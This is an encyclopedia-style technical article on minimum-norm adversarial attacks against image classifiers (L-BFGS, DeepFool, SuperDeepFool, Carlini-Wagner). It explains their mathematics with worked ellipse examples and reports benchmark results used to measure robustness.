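# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks: DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and their successors

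## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

A minimum-norm adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel images it had classified correctly. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples and described a search for the closest one to each image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a faster search, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced a more accurate one. Researchers use these attacks mostly to measure how much worst-case disturbance a classifier tolerates at a given input, based on the length of the smallest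 change that alters its answer.

### Terms

A classifier maps an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, to one of several classes. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, it chooses cat, with probability 0.87.

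The logit margin is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the correct class, so here it is 3 − 5 = −2. It is negative when the network classifies the image correctly and positive once the label has changed. Some papers use the opposite sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes have equal logits. An image with logits 4, 4 and 1 lies on it.

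An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x to produce the attacked input x + δ. An Lp norm measures the size of δ. L0 counts the coordinates that change, L1 sums the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length and L∞ is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), these are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Carlini and Wagner warn that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

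Every Lp norm with p of at least 1 has a dual norm Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. The dual norm of a score's gradient is the fastest rate at which a perturbation measured in Lp can raise that score. For a linear score with gradient w = (3, −4), if no coordinate may change by more than ε, the best perturbation is δ = (ε, −ε), which raises the score by 7ε, where 7 is the L1 norm of w. If instead the Euclidean length of δ may not exceed ε, the largest increase is 5ε, where 5 is the L2 norm of w. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the L∞ case to explain adversarial examples. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, a change of ε per pixel can move a linear score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed.

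The box constraint requires every pixel of the attacked image to stay in its valid range, usually 0 to 1. With that range, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1.

### The problem

For an input x with d coordinates and correct label y, a minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimize ‖δ‖p

subject to: the label of x + δ is not y, and x + δ lies in [0, 1]^d.

The norm of the solution is the minimal adversarial distance of x, which is zero when the classifier already gets x wrong. The formulation of the problem has hardly changed since 2013, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses it.

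A classifier with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand. Let the correct class have the logit 4 everywhere, and let the other class have the logit x₁² + 4x₂². The logit margin is then

f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4,

and the label changes when f is positive. The decision boundary is an ellipse around the origin that reaches out to 2 along the first axis and to 1 along the second. The attack starts at (1, 0.5), inside the ellipse, where f = 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. The coordinates are not pixels, so there is no box constraint.

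At the boundary point closest to the start, the line from the start must meet the ellipse at a right angle, since otherwise a small slide along the ellipse would shorten it. The gradient of f, which is (2x₁, 8x₂), is perpendicular to the ellipse. So δ must be a multiple of the gradient at the point where it lands:

(x₁ − 1, x₂ − 0.5) = μ · (x₁, 4x₂) for some number μ.

Solving each coordinate gives x₁ = 1/(1 − μ) and x₂ = 0.5/(1 − 4μ). Putting these into the equation of the ellipse leaves a single unknown:

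1/(1 − μ)² + 1/(1 − 4μ)² = 4.

At μ = 0 the left side is 2. At μ = 0.1 it is 4.012, which is slightly too large, and at μ = 0.0997 it is 4.000. The nearest boundary point is therefore about (1.111, 0.832), and the perturbation is (0.111, 0.332), with an L2 norm of 0.350. The equation's only other solution, near μ = 1.50, gives the farthest point of the ellipse, so 0.350 is the minimal distance to the boundary. Since f is exactly zero there, an attack has to go slightly further to change the label.

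The nearest boundary point depends on the norm. Under L∞, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves both coordinates by 0.272. Under L1, it changes only x₂, by 0.366. If a box constraint kept both coordinates between 0 and 1, the point (1.111, 0.832) would be out of reach, and the nearest valid boundary point would be (1, 0.866), at L2 distance 0.366.

### Why attacks give only upper bounds

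The norm is easy to minimize, but the constraint makes the problem hard. Optimization is well-behaved when the allowed points form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two allowed points contains only allowed points. The inputs with a changed label rarely form such a set. They don't even for the ellipse, where f is positive at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) but negative halfway between them.

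Moving the start from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.1) introduces a local minimum where a search can get stuck. The nearest boundary point is now (0, 1), at distance 0.9. The point (0, −1) is at distance 1.1, but it is closer to the start than any of its neighbours on the ellipse, so a search that makes only small improvements will stay there if it arrives. Deep networks are harder to search than this example because their boundaries curve in thousands of dimensions at once, and nobody can list the local minima. The label also has no useful gradient for an optimizer to follow, because it jumps from one class to another. Attacks therefore replace it with something smooth, such as the logit margin, and differ a good deal in how they do so.

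*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing the true distance exactly is usually intractable. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on it. Suppose an attack on the running example returns δ = (0.272, 0.272), the L∞ solution. This perturbation changes the label and has an L2 norm of 0.384, so the minimal L2 distance is at most 0.384, but the result doesn't show that a perturbation of norm 0.350 would also work. An attack that fails to find a perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation changes the label, which is much harder to obtain.

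A weak attack can only make a classifier look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5% but failed completely against theirs. A loose bound can still be good enough for some purposes. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses one of the fastest attacks to bound the distance from a point to the boundary, although the bound is looser as a result.

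### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t, so its constraint becomes "the label of x + δ is t". The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong classes. Targeted distances can differ widely. In one of Carlini and Wagner's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the mean L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target class of each image, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

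Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input. Later work combines these approaches. Scionis and colleagues run a separate attack toward each of the nine most probable wrong classes but accept any misclassification found along the way, because the target only guides the search.

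### Fixed-budget attacks and the robustness curve

A second family, fixed-budget attacks, looks for any perturbation δ that causes a misclassification within a preset radius ε, so that ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. These attacks usually work by maximizing the classifier's loss inside that ball.

The simplest attack with a fixed perturbation limit ε is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes a single step, x + ε · sign(∇J), where J is the training loss and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. Every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the attack associated with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), instead takes many small gradient steps. If a step takes the point outside the ball of radius ε around the original input, the attack moves it back into the ball before continuing.

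Set to an L2 budget of 0.3 on the running example, any such attack fails, and rightly so. At 0.5 a competent one succeeds, and all that its success establishes is that the minimal distance is no more than 0.5. A minimum-norm attack returns a number for each input, and those numbers settle every radius together. If d(x) is the distance found for input x, then

accuracy at radius ε = the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε.

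Suppose five test inputs have distances 0, 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9, where the first is 0 because the classifier already gets it wrong. Accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.3 and 20% at ε = 0.5. Plotting accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation because the whole curve can be computed without rerunning the attack (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021). AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, works at one radius at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten radii for each model and interpolate to get a comparable curve. Because the distances an attack finds are upper bounds, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

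*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, argues that minimal perturbations are good for studying how sensitive a model is, but that attacks which maximize the model's confidence in a wrong answer are better suited to security assessments. This argument has some force, because a minimum-norm attack stops at the decision boundary, where the classifier is close to undecided, and a real attacker who is free to go further has no reason to stop there. But both kinds of attack estimate the same quantity when the goal is to measure how many inputs survive at radius ε, so the choice between them then depends on which searches better.

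### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues set out the problem in its targeted form, with the L2 norm and the box constraint, and then replaced it with one that an optimizer can handle:

minimize c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

The loss, usually the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the target class t a high probability. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty constant c weights the distance. For a given c, the sum of the loss and the weighted distance was minimized with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The version used keeps each coordinate within upper and lower limits. An outer line search then adjusted c.

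In the running example, the probability of the other class is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the search minimizes c·‖δ‖² + log(1 + e^(−f(x + δ))), with the distance squared as in Carlini and Wagner's restatement.

| c | Length of the minimizing δ | f at the end point | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.212 | −0.89 | no |
| 5.02 | 0.350 | 0.00 | on the boundary |
| 4 | 0.391 | 0.30 | yes |

The constant c multiplies the distance term, so the minimizer stops short of the boundary when c is too large and overshoots it when c is too small. The best c is the largest one that still changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding the c that yields the closest adversarial example, for instance by bisection.

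In the example, the method recovers the exact answer because the objective is convex for c of 4 or more. Szegedy and colleagues note that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so the method only approximates the smallest change. It still found small distortions that changed the classifiers' decisions. On six small MNIST classifiers, an average distortion of between 0.058 and 0.14 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. That corresponds to L2 norms of roughly 1.6 to 3.9 over the 784 pixels. By comparison, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable to a person.

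The L-BFGS attack is slow because each value of c requires a complete minimization, each step of which needs forward and backward passes through the network, and the line search repeats this for every image and every target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the attack on a 2015 laptop at more than 2 and more than 4 seconds per image for two small MNIST networks, and at more than 50 seconds for a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The fast gradient sign method took between 10 and 180 milliseconds on the same networks, but its perturbations were about three to five times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues partly blamed L-BFGS for the lack of extensive early experiments with training on adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave no L-BFGS figures for the two networks they tested on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, and wrote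 that the method does not scale to large datasets.

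## DeepFool: stepping to a linearized boundary

DeepFool has no penalty constant, so it avoids the repeated minimizations of the L-BFGS attack. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply it repeatedly. The attack approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes.

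### The linear case

Suppose the logit margin is a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. The decision boundary is then a hyperplane, the set of points where w·x + b = 0, which in two dimensions is a straight line. A correctly classified input has f(x) < 0, and a perturbation δ takes it to the boundary when

w·δ = −f(x).

Any δ splits into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes δ longer but adds nothing to w·δ, so the shortest solution has no such part and δ = t·w for some number t. Substituting this gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖₂², and therefore

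δ = −(f(x)/‖w‖₂²) · w, with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and x = (1, 0.5), the margin is −5 and ‖w‖₂ is 5, so the boundary is at distance 1 and the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). The perturbation's length is how far the margin lies below zero, divided by the most the margin can rise per unit of distance.

### The iteration for two classes

The margin of a neural network is not linear, but close to any point xᵢ the gradient supplies a linear approximation:

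f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r.

DeepFool starts from the original input, x₀ = x, and puts this approximation into the formula above:

rᵢ = −(f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²) · ∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

It stops at the first point where the label differs from the original one, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

In the running example, f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 and the attack starts at (1, 0.5), where f is −2 and the gradient is (2, 4). The squared length of the gradient is 20, so the step is (2/20)·(2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4). It lands at (1.2, 0.9), where f = 1.44 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.68. The label has changed, so the attack stops after one step with a perturbation of length 0.447. The true distance to the boundary is 0.350, so the perturbation is 28% too long. The step overshoots because f curves upward, rising faster than its tangent predicts, and is already well above zero where the tangent reaches zero.

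If the margin curves the other way along the step, each step falls short, and the points can approach the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this happens often. They therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η to push the point across the boundary. In their experiments η = 0.02, which makes the perturbation 2% longer.

### More than two classes

With several classes there is one boundary for each wrong class k, the set of points where its logit f_k equals the logit f_y of the class the network currently assigns. If all the logits are linear, each of these boundaries is a hyperplane, and the inputs that keep their label form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The smallest perturbation leads to the nearest face. Writing w_k for the gradient of f_k − f_y, the distance to the hyperplane of class k is

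|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖w_k‖₂,

and DeepFool computes this number for every wrong class, picks the smallest, and steps to that hyperplane with the two-class formula. Some of the hyperplanes may lie behind others and form no part of the polyhedron's surface, but this cannot be true of the nearest one.

The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the closest. The earlier photograph has logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. Suppose the gradient of the dog–cat difference has length 1 and that of the fox–cat difference has length 4. Dog's logit is 2 below cat's, so the linearized boundary between them is 2/1 = 2 away. Fox's logit is 4 below cat's, but its linearized boundary is only 4/4 = 1 away, so DeepFool steps toward fox.

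For a real network the faces are curved, so at each step DeepFool approximates them with flat faces computed from the current gradients and again chooses the nearest. The chosen class can therefore change between steps, in which case part of the earlier movement was toward a face that the attack no longer targets.

Comparing all the faces requires the gradient of every logit, and each gradient needs its own backward pass through the network, so each step takes ten backward passes for a classifier with ten classes and a thousand for an ImageNet classifier. Software libraries avoid most of this computation by considering only the most likely classes. Foolbox, a library of attack code, limits DeepFool to the 10 most likely classes and 50 steps by default. According to its documentation, a small number of candidates is usually sufficient and much faster. CleverHans, another such library, also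 computes gradients only for the top candidates. This shortcut can miss a class like fox in the example above, whose logit is far behind but whose gradient is steep, although a class outside the top ten would need a very steep gradient to be the nearest.

### Other norms

The formula for the Lp norm follows from the same deficit and rate. The rate is now the dual norm ‖w‖_q, so the distance to the hyperplane becomes |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. DeepFool uses this distance to choose the nearest face and then takes the step that attains it:

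r = (|f|/‖w‖_q^q) · |w|^(q−1) · sign(w), with powers, signs and products taken coordinate by coordinate.

For p = 2 this is the formula already derived. For L∞, where q = 1, it becomes (|f|/‖w‖₁) · sign(w), which moves every coordinate by the same amount. In the running example, the gradient (2, 4) has L1 norm 6, so the L∞ step moves both coordinates by 2/6 = 0.333, compared with an optimum of 0.272. In the limiting case of L1, only the coordinate with the largest gradient moves, so x₂ rises by 2/4 = 0.5, compared with an optimum of 0.366. Under all three norms, the step changes the label but is longer than necessary.

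DeepFool has no box constraint. An implementation can clip the attacked image to the valid range afterwards. Any change from clipping shortens the perturbation, but it may also undo the change of label.

### Newton's method, and why the total is not the shortest

Newton's method solves an equation in one unknown by following the tangent to the point where it crosses zero, then repeating from there. The boundary equation f(x) = 0 has as many unknowns as the image has pixels, so the tangent crosses zero on a whole hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the point on it nearest the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that in the two-class case this is known as the normal flow method, and that it can also be read as gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

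The connection to Newton's method explains why the attack is fast, since Newton's method converges very quickly once it is close to a solution. It also explains the attack's main weakness, because Newton's method finds a solution of f(x) = 0, not necessarily the one nearest the original input. Each DeepFool step is the shortest one from the current point to the linearized boundary, but nothing in the algorithm keeps the sum of the steps short. After the first step, the algorithm uses the original input only to determine which label has to change.

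The same ellipse shows the effect when the attack starts outside it. At (4, 1) the other class has the higher logit and f = 16, and the attack must bring f below zero. The gradient is (8, 8), so the first step is (−1, −1) and leads to (3, 0). From there the gradient and all later steps lie along the first axis, and the points (2.167, 0), (2.006, 0) and so on converge to (2, 0). The margin falls from 16 to 5, 0.69 and 0.026. In the limit the steps add up to (−2, −1), with length 2.236, but the nearest point of the ellipse is (1.962, 0.194), at distance 2.192. The first step makes x₂ too low, and no later step raises it. This start also needs the overshoot, because the points approach the ellipse from outside and never enter it. Multiplying the sum of the first three steps by 1.02 moves the endpoint just inside the ellipse, to (1.967, −0.02).

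The excess before the overshoot is only 2% here, but the example has two dimensions and a smooth oval boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm is greedy and might not reach the optimum, but they believed that the very small perturbations it found in practice were good approximations of the minimal ones. In 2015 they had no exact distances to check this against, so they could only compare DeepFool with other attacks.

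### The 2015 experiments

For each network they reported the average of ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image, along with the time needed per image. The times are for a laptop in the first four rows and a graphics card in the ImageNet rows.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s |
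| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 in 0.05 s | 0.12 in over 2 s | 0.39 in 0.01 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 in 0.22 s | 0.039 in over 7 s | 0.13 in 0.05 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 in 0.51 s | not run | 0.035 in 0.05 s |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 in 0.80 s | not run | 0.047 in 0.08 s |

DeepFool found the shortest perturbations on all six networks, usually in fewer than three iterations. On the networks where L-BFGS ran, it took more than 30 times as long and its perturbations were 4% to 30% longer. A perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm (1.9 × 10⁻³) was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer. According to the paper, these were the first quantitative measurements of this kind for leading ImageNet classifiers. Under the L∞ norm, on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's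 perturbations were between a third and a little over half the size of those from the fast gradient sign method.

The table's comparison of DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method is uneven. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method with the same ε for every image in a dataset, choosing the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. Images close to the boundary thus received perturbations as large as images far from it did, whereas DeepFool adapted the length to each image. The 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet therefore reflects both the cruder direction of the fast gradient sign method and its use of one length for the whole dataset.

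A later benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), removed the second handicap. It ran more than a hundred attack implementations with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and when an attack required a fixed budget, it searched for the smallest successful ε for each image. An attack scores 100 if it matches, on every image, the shortest perturbation that any tested attack found. On five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with some defence, Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 46.8 under L∞, and the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9. Under L2, DeepFool scored 40.6, the one-step gradient method 37.9 and the best attack 92.9. DeepFool ranked among the five worst attacks under each norm.

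Results also depend on the implementation. The DeepFool in ART, a third library, changed the label for only 84.9% of the images and scored 32.3 under L2. It used 1,341 backward passes per image, while Foolbox's used 255. DeepFool still has the advantage of stopping early. In the same L2 tests, Foolbox's version ran in 21 seconds, and the best attack took 278. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had already reported shorter perturbations than DeepFool's, with a much slower attack.

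### SuperDeepFool

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) examines why DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary. A minimal L2 perturbation δ must satisfy two conditions. It must end on the decision boundary, so that any shortened copy γδ with γ below 1 leaves the label unchanged. It must also be orthogonal to the boundary at that point, and so parallel to the gradient of the margin there. Section 1 used the second condition to solve the ellipse by hand.

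DeepFool fails both tests on trained networks. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the share of images that stayed misclassified began to fall sharply only near γ = 0.9. Many of the perturbations were therefore around 10% longer than necessary in their own direction. The errors in direction were larger. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point should be 1 but averaged 0.89 for the small LeNet, 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger network, WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so the ResNet-18 perturbations were almost parallel to the boundary where they crossed it.

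Their remedy is a projection step. Let x̃ be the misclassified point at which DeepFool stops and w the gradient there of the new class's logit minus the original class's. The step replaces x̃ by

x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w/‖w‖₂²) · w.

This is the formula for the linear case again, applied from the original input x₀ to the hyperplane through x̃ perpendicular to w. The projection gives the shortest path from x₀ to a flat approximation of the boundary, whereas DeepFool never returns to x₀. The approximation is reasonable if the boundary bends little near ordinary images, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite earlier geometric studies of deep networks to support this assumption.

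The complete attack runs DeepFool until the label changes, projects once, and checks the label. If the projected point is back in the original class, the attack repeats both steps from that point. Once a projected point keeps its wrong label, the attack uses a line search to look for the shortest multiple of the perturbation that still changes the label.

In the running example, DeepFool stops at (1.2, 0.9), where the gradient is (2.4, 7.2), parallel to (1, 3). Projecting the perturbation (0.2, 0.4) onto that direction gives (0.14, 0.42). This shortens the perturbation only from 0.447 to 0.443, but it improves its direction. The point (1.14, 0.92) is still misclassified, so the loop ends. A search along the line from (1, 0.5) towards (1.14, 0.92) meets the ellipse at (1.111, 0.832), at distance 0.350, which agrees with the exact solution to three decimals. The same search along DeepFool's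 original direction stops at distance 0.353.

On the ellipse, the line search removes nearly all of the excess, and the projection removes the last 0.003. On a trained network, an undefended WRN-28-10, most of the improvement came from the change in direction instead. A line search reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool found 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were still well short of orthogonal to the boundary, with cosines averaging only 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WRN-28-10.

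The paper also tried other schedules, written SDF(m, n) for m DeepFool steps followed by n projections. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the average number of gradient computations per image and the median distances were:

| Attack | Gradients | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
| SDF(∞, 1), the version called SuperDeepFool | 32 | 0.10 |

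Repeating the projection made the result slightly worse. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle it corrects, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that several in a row pull the point back from the boundary that the DeepFool steps had just reached.

They then compared SuperDeepFool with the Carlini–Wagner attack and four later minimum-norm attacks. The next table gives median L2 distances, with gradient computations per image in brackets. Its last column shows the smallest median distance among the other attacks and the fewest gradient computations any of them needed to reach it.

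| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) |
| Robustly trained network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) |

SuperDeepFool's advantage over the other attacks is mostly that it needs less computation. In the first three rows its median is shorter by 0.01, the smallest difference visible after rounding, and on MNIST one competitor found shorter perturbations using about twenty times as many gradients. On an undefended MNIST network, the results of all the attacks tested were within 0.03 of each other, though that test left out DeepFool. In run times measured on one machine, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds on the undefended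 WRN-28-10, the four later attacks took between 1.42 and 2.33, and Carlini–Wagner took 735.

The improvement over DeepFool is much larger, though its exact size is uncertain. The paper reports a median for DeepFool of 0.26 on an undefended WRN-28-10 in this comparison, but 0.19 for the same architecture in the line-search experiment, and doesn't explain the difference.

An error of this size matters more because it varies between networks, which can distort DeepFool's ranking of them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example using a ResNet-18 trained with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Pooling helped under both attacks, but most of the effect that DeepFool measured came from its failure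 to find the shorter perturbations.

SuperDeepFool's distances are also upper bounds, because the two conditions are necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. In the running example, the point on the ellipse farthest from the start, near (−1.99, −0.10), also lies on the boundary with the perturbation at right angles to it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeated DeepFool steps converge to the boundary if the gradient neither vanishes nor changes too quickly and the boundary is near enough. They also prove that repeated projections converge either to an orthogonal perturbation or to zero. They have no such result for alternating the two, which is the attack they recommend.

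SuperDeepFool works mainly for untargeted L2 perturbations. A version that aims at one chosen class succeeded on 98.2% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A simple adaptation to L∞ gave median distances of 0.019 and 0.027 on two robust CIFAR-10 networks, smaller than the 0.024 and 0.035 of the best alternative. The paper leaves a fuller evaluation of both to future work. Like other attacks that depend on gradients, SuperDeepFool can fail under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless for finding nearby adversarial examples.

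Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool's perturbations for both measurement and further training, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later did the same with SuperDeepFool's. The measurements of SuperDeepFool come from its developers, one of whom also helped create DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues did not include SuperDeepFool in their ranking of attacks.

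## The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack: a penalty on distance and logit margin

The penalty method of the L-BFGS attack accounts for the distance from the original input at every step, which DeepFool does not do. Carlini and Wagner kept this method but replaced its loss, its handling of the box constraint and its optimizer, choosing each replacement by experiment.

### The objective

For a target class t, the attack minimizes

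‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ).

The function g compares logits. If Z_i is the logit of class i, then

g(x′) = max( (largest Z_i(x′) among the classes other than t) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, g measures how far the target's logit lies below the highest competing logit. For the photograph with logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, g is 4 when fox is the target. It falls to zero when fox's logit matches the highest competing logit, and stays there if fox's logit rises further. A function that slopes down to a flat stretch like this is called a hinge. While fox is behind, the term c·g pushes the image toward fox and the distance term pulls it back. Once fox leads, only the distance term has a gradient, so the optimizer moves the image straight back toward the original. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) names this as the main benefit of the hinge over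 the cross-entropy used in the L-BFGS attack.

The confidence parameter κ sets the logit margin at which the hinge becomes flat. With κ = 3, the hinge keeps decreasing until fox leads every other class by 3 logits. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measure distances and raise it when they want an adversarial example that a second network will also misclassify.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is targeted. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the untargeted form, which subtracts the largest wrong logit from the correct one. In terms of the logit margin f, it is max(−f, −κ).

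In the running example, with f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, a start at (1, 0.5) and κ = 0, the attack therefore minimizes ‖δ‖² + c·max(−f(x + δ), 0). Inside the ellipse the gradient of this sum is zero where

δ = c · (x₁, 4x₂),

which is the equation that gave the exact solution by hand, with c in place of μ. The minimizer is thus x₁ = 1/(1 − c), x₂ = 0.5/(1 − 4c) for as long as that point lies inside the ellipse. At c = 0.05 it is about (1.053, 0.625), where f = −1.33, so the attack stops well short of the boundary. As c grows the end point moves outward, and near c = 0.0997 it reaches (1.111, 0.832), the nearest boundary point, at distance 0.350. Setting κ = 1 asks for f = 1 instead of f = 0. The perturbation then needs a length of 0.483 and c has to be at least 0.120.

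### When the penalty gives the same answer as the constraint

Carlini and Wagner call the penalized and constrained problems equivalent, meaning that some c > 0 gives both the same optimal solution. In the running example, every c from 0.0997 upward does so. This is an advantage over the smooth cross-entropy loss of the L-BFGS attack, for which only c = 5.02 put the end point exactly on the ellipse.

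The threshold has a simple explanation. Suppose the search sits at the nearest boundary point, at distance d, and considers retreating toward the original input by a small amount h. The retreat lowers ‖δ‖² by about 2dh. It also makes the margin negative again by about ‖∇f‖·h, which costs c·‖∇f‖·h. Staying on the boundary is the better choice when

c ≥ 2d/‖∇f‖.

In the example, the gradient at (1.111, 0.832) has length 7.01, and 2 · 0.350/7.01 is 0.0997.

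The equivalence fails if the margin flattens out where it crosses zero. For example, if a one-dimensional input starts at 0 and the margin is (x − 1)³, the label changes at x = 1. The attack minimizes x² + c(1 − x)³, and because the second term has zero slope at x = 1, the minimizer stays below 1 for every c. At c = 100 it is 0.92. A non-zero gradient at the nearest boundary points rules this out (leaving the box constraint aside), but c may still have to be larger than 2d/‖∇f‖, because if the margin comes close to zero at some point much nearer than the boundary, a small c gives that point a lower objective value than the boundary.

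The smallest c that works varies from image to image because d and ‖∇f‖ do. Rony and colleagues plotted the best c that the attack found for each MNIST image, and the values ran from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold range. Adversarially trained networks often needed a higher c. One reason is that such training is meant to increase d, and c grows with d in the formula.

### Why a large c misleads gradient descent

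A very large c is not safe, even if every c above the threshold has the same minimizer, because c affects the path the optimizer takes from the original image. At the start δ is zero, so the distance term has zero gradient and the first step follows the gradient of the margin. With a large c that step is long. Carlini and Wagner call this behaviour overly greedy because the search follows the steepest decrease in the loss without accounting for distance until the label has changed.

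A large c adds little distance from (1, 0.5), where the gradient points almost at the nearest boundary point. It adds more from (1, 0.1). The nearest boundary point is then (1.278, 0.769), at distance 0.725, but the gradient at the start is (2, 0.8), which points mostly sideways. A large c pushes the search out of the ellipse along that line. Outside, only the distance term acts, and it pulls the point back along the same line, which crosses the ellipse at distance 0.873, 20% too far. When the point slips back inside, the hinge pushes it out again in a better direction, so in this example the distance improves with each round trip. In a deep network, the search can get stuck in many more places, and the first push may take it into a region that it never leaves.

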